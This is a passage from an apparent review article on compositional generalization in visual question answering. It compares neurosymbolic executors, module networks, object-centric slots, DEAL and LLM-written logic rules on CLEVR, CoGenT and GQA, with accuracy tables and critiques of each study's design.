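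New combinations of phrases caused similar trouble for question parsers. On CLOSURE, Bahdanau and colleagues found that the parsers in NS-VQA and in module networks often produced wrong programs. Module networks also made many errors when given the correct programs. Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that the modules, which pass large blocks of numbers to each other, had each adapted to the modules they were connected to during training. A redesigned version that passes much smaller outputs did far better when its modules were arranged in new ways. NS-VQA's hand-written functions can't have this problem, because a filter for red objects works the same way wherever it appears in a program.

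### Separate objects without a written executor

A less drastic separation divides the image into objects but leaves the reasoning to a trained network. In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of representing an image. The ordinary version was the 256 tokens produced by DINOv2, a widely used image encoder. The object-centred version condensed these tokens into seven "slots", each intended to hold one object or the background.

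The researchers reserved a fifth of all combinations of object properties for testing and varied how many of the others appeared in training. They trained a small or a larger network to answer questions from each representation. The table gives accuracy in percent on the reserved combinations in CLEVRTex, a version of CLEVR with richer textures.

| Combinations seen in training | Answering network | Ordinary | Object-centred |
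|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | small | 69.5 | 76.5 |
| 40% | small | 58.8 | 71.1 |
| 20% | small | 50.0 | 55.6 |
| 80% | larger | 85.4 | 82.5 |
| 40% | larger | 70.3 | 73.3 |
| 20% | larger | 55.4 | 55.5 |

Slots helped most when the answering network was small, but on two other sets of computer-generated scenes they changed the small network's accuracy by less than two percentage points. They needed less computation, but they did not solve the problem of new combinations.

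In Kapl and colleagues' most informative test, a network received the true properties of every object instead of an image. It scored almost 100% on the new combinations after training on 80% of the others, but struggled to reach 80% accuracy after training on 20% of them. Because the network had no image to misread, the lower score came from learning to reason from too narrow a range of objects, not from errors in perception.

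*Disentanglement-Based Equivariant Learning for Compositional VQA* tries to fix this through training. Its method, DEAL, first trains the encoder to keep each feature stable when the features around it change, so that the feature for "red" does not depend on "cylinder". It then swaps features between two training examples and trains the network to shift its output accordingly, by an amount that depends on how much the swapped features matter. This exposes the network to combinations that its training images lack.

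DEAL scored 88.2% on CoGenT's new pairings and 99.2% on the familiar ones. The next best system in the paper's comparison, LXMERT, scored 86.7% on the new pairings. The comparison includes NS-VQA's score of 63.9% but leaves out the 98.4% that NS-VQA reached with grey images. DEAL is still a more general remedy, because nobody has to specify which attribute is misleading. It also needs no programs, although it starts with a pretrained object detector and language encoder.

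### Training the parts apart and together

*Grounding vs. Compositionality* (Shahid and Rothe, 2026) tests whether recognizing symbols reliably is enough for a system to reason about new combinations of them, using pictures of number puzzles instead of visual questions. The full model estimates the digit in each cell, then repeatedly revises its estimates to satisfy the puzzle's rules. Training rewards it for getting closer to the solution at each step. A "grounding-only" model goes from the picture to the finished puzzle in one step.

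| What was new in the test | Full model (%) | Grounding-only model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 62 | 8 |
| Arithmetic rules | 52 | 22 |
| Longer chains of deduction | 36 | 4 |

Both models recognized about 95% of the digits they had trained on. A third, "reasoning-only" model received the correct digits as symbols instead of a picture. On average, it solved eight fewer puzzles out of 50 than the full model. Shahid and Rothe conclude that grounding is necessary but not sufficient for compositional generalization.

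There is reasonably good evidence that grounding is not sufficient, but the "grounding-only" model was trained to produce the finished puzzle, which takes more than recognizing digits. The comparison is therefore largely between solving the puzzle in one step and solving it in several.

The evidence that grounding is necessary is weaker. The reasoning-only model had perfect symbols, so it can't have failed for lack of them. Shahid and Rothe suggest that learning from uncertain readings made the full model's reasoning more robust, which supports training the parts together. On the puzzles with new digits, the full model solved 31 of 50 despite naming almost none of the digits correctly, so it seems to have needed only to tell them apart.

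### Programs and rules from language models

A question parser trained on CLEVR can handle only CLEVR's phrases and operations. VisProg and ViperGPT avoid this limit by having a general language model write the program, which then calls existing vision models to find objects or answer simpler questions. They can handle much more varied questions, but their answers still depend on the vision models' output. A correct program that counts the mugs on a table will give the wrong number if the detector misses one.

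Language models can also write the executor's rules. In *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering*, Eiter, Higuera Ruiz and Oetsch (2026) started with working sets of logic rules, 72 for CLEVR and 60 for GQA. They removed the rules for one operation at a time and asked a language model to replace them, using at most ten example questions. They tested each proposal with a logic solver, returned any errors to the model, and kept a rule only if it also gave the right answers to earlier examples.

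| Language model | CLEVR (%) | GQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| GPT-4o | 99.4 | 99.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.1 | 88.5 |

These scores measure reasoning alone, because the solver received correct scene facts and correct programs instead of images and questions. They also include test questions that didn't need the missing operation. The remaining errors came from rules that contained symbols the solver could not read, gave the wrong answer, or conflicted with rules the system had already accepted.

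The models could also add operations that GQA lacks. GPT-4o wrote perfect rules for counting the objects in a class and for finding isolated objects, and its rule for whether one object lies between two others was about 97% accurate. Adding operations could help with human-written questions that a fixed list doesn't cover.

With exact rules, however, one wrong step can leave a system without an answer. Eiter and colleagues illustrate their method with a program for the question "Is there a small green cube in the scene?" The program includes a *unique* step, which allows only one matching object, but their sample scene contains two small green cubes. If the program is meant to run on that scene, the solver would find no valid answer, although the correct answer is "yes".

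### The cost in photographs

Separating seeing from reasoning helps less when perception gets harder. Yi and colleagues' NS-VQA scored 87.3% on scenes from the video game Minecraft, and most of its errors involved objects largely hidden behind others. Hu and colleagues' module network approach beat the best earlier attention system by 15 points on CLEVR, but on photographs in the VQA dataset it scored 64.9%, compared with 64.7% for a leading system without modules.

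Correct programs don't close the gap on photographs either. In the DEAL paper's comparison, two module networks that received the correct program for every GQA question scored 65.2% and 67.8%. MDETR, which learned from 1.3 million image-text pairs and used no programs, scored 73.9%. On 200 questions that combine GQA's phrases in new ways, the module networks scored 53.7% and 51.5%, MDETR 59.0% and DEAL 61.4%. DEAL's lead over MDETR is about five questions, but the module networks' drops of 11.5 and 16.3 points are large. Since their programs were correct, the trained modules must have misread the photographs or carried out the steps badly.

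With photographs, a fully separated system also has to decide what to put in the list, because no list made in advance can include everything someone might ask about. NS-VQA stores each CLEVR scene in under 100 bytes, because five kinds of property are enough to answer any question in the dataset. GQA has 1,878 possible answers, compared with CLEVR's 28, and a question might be about a logo, a facial expression or whether a person is holding an umbrella.

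The GQA system that Eiter and colleagues build on reads the question first and extracts only the facts needed to answer it. It uses general vision models that can search for objects described in words, so it isn't limited to a fixed set of labels. But this makes the visual step depend on the question parser, and if the parser misinterprets a phrase, the vision models can search for the wrong thing.

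Turning a photograph into definite labels also discards uncertainty. If a parser gives a jacket a 55% probability of being blue and a 45% probability of being green, but lists it only as "blue", the executor can't match it to a question about "the green jacket". Some newer logic-based systems pass on the probabilities of all the labels, so the reasoning part can choose the label that fits the question. This can help when a label is uncertain, but not when the vision model failed to detect the object at all.
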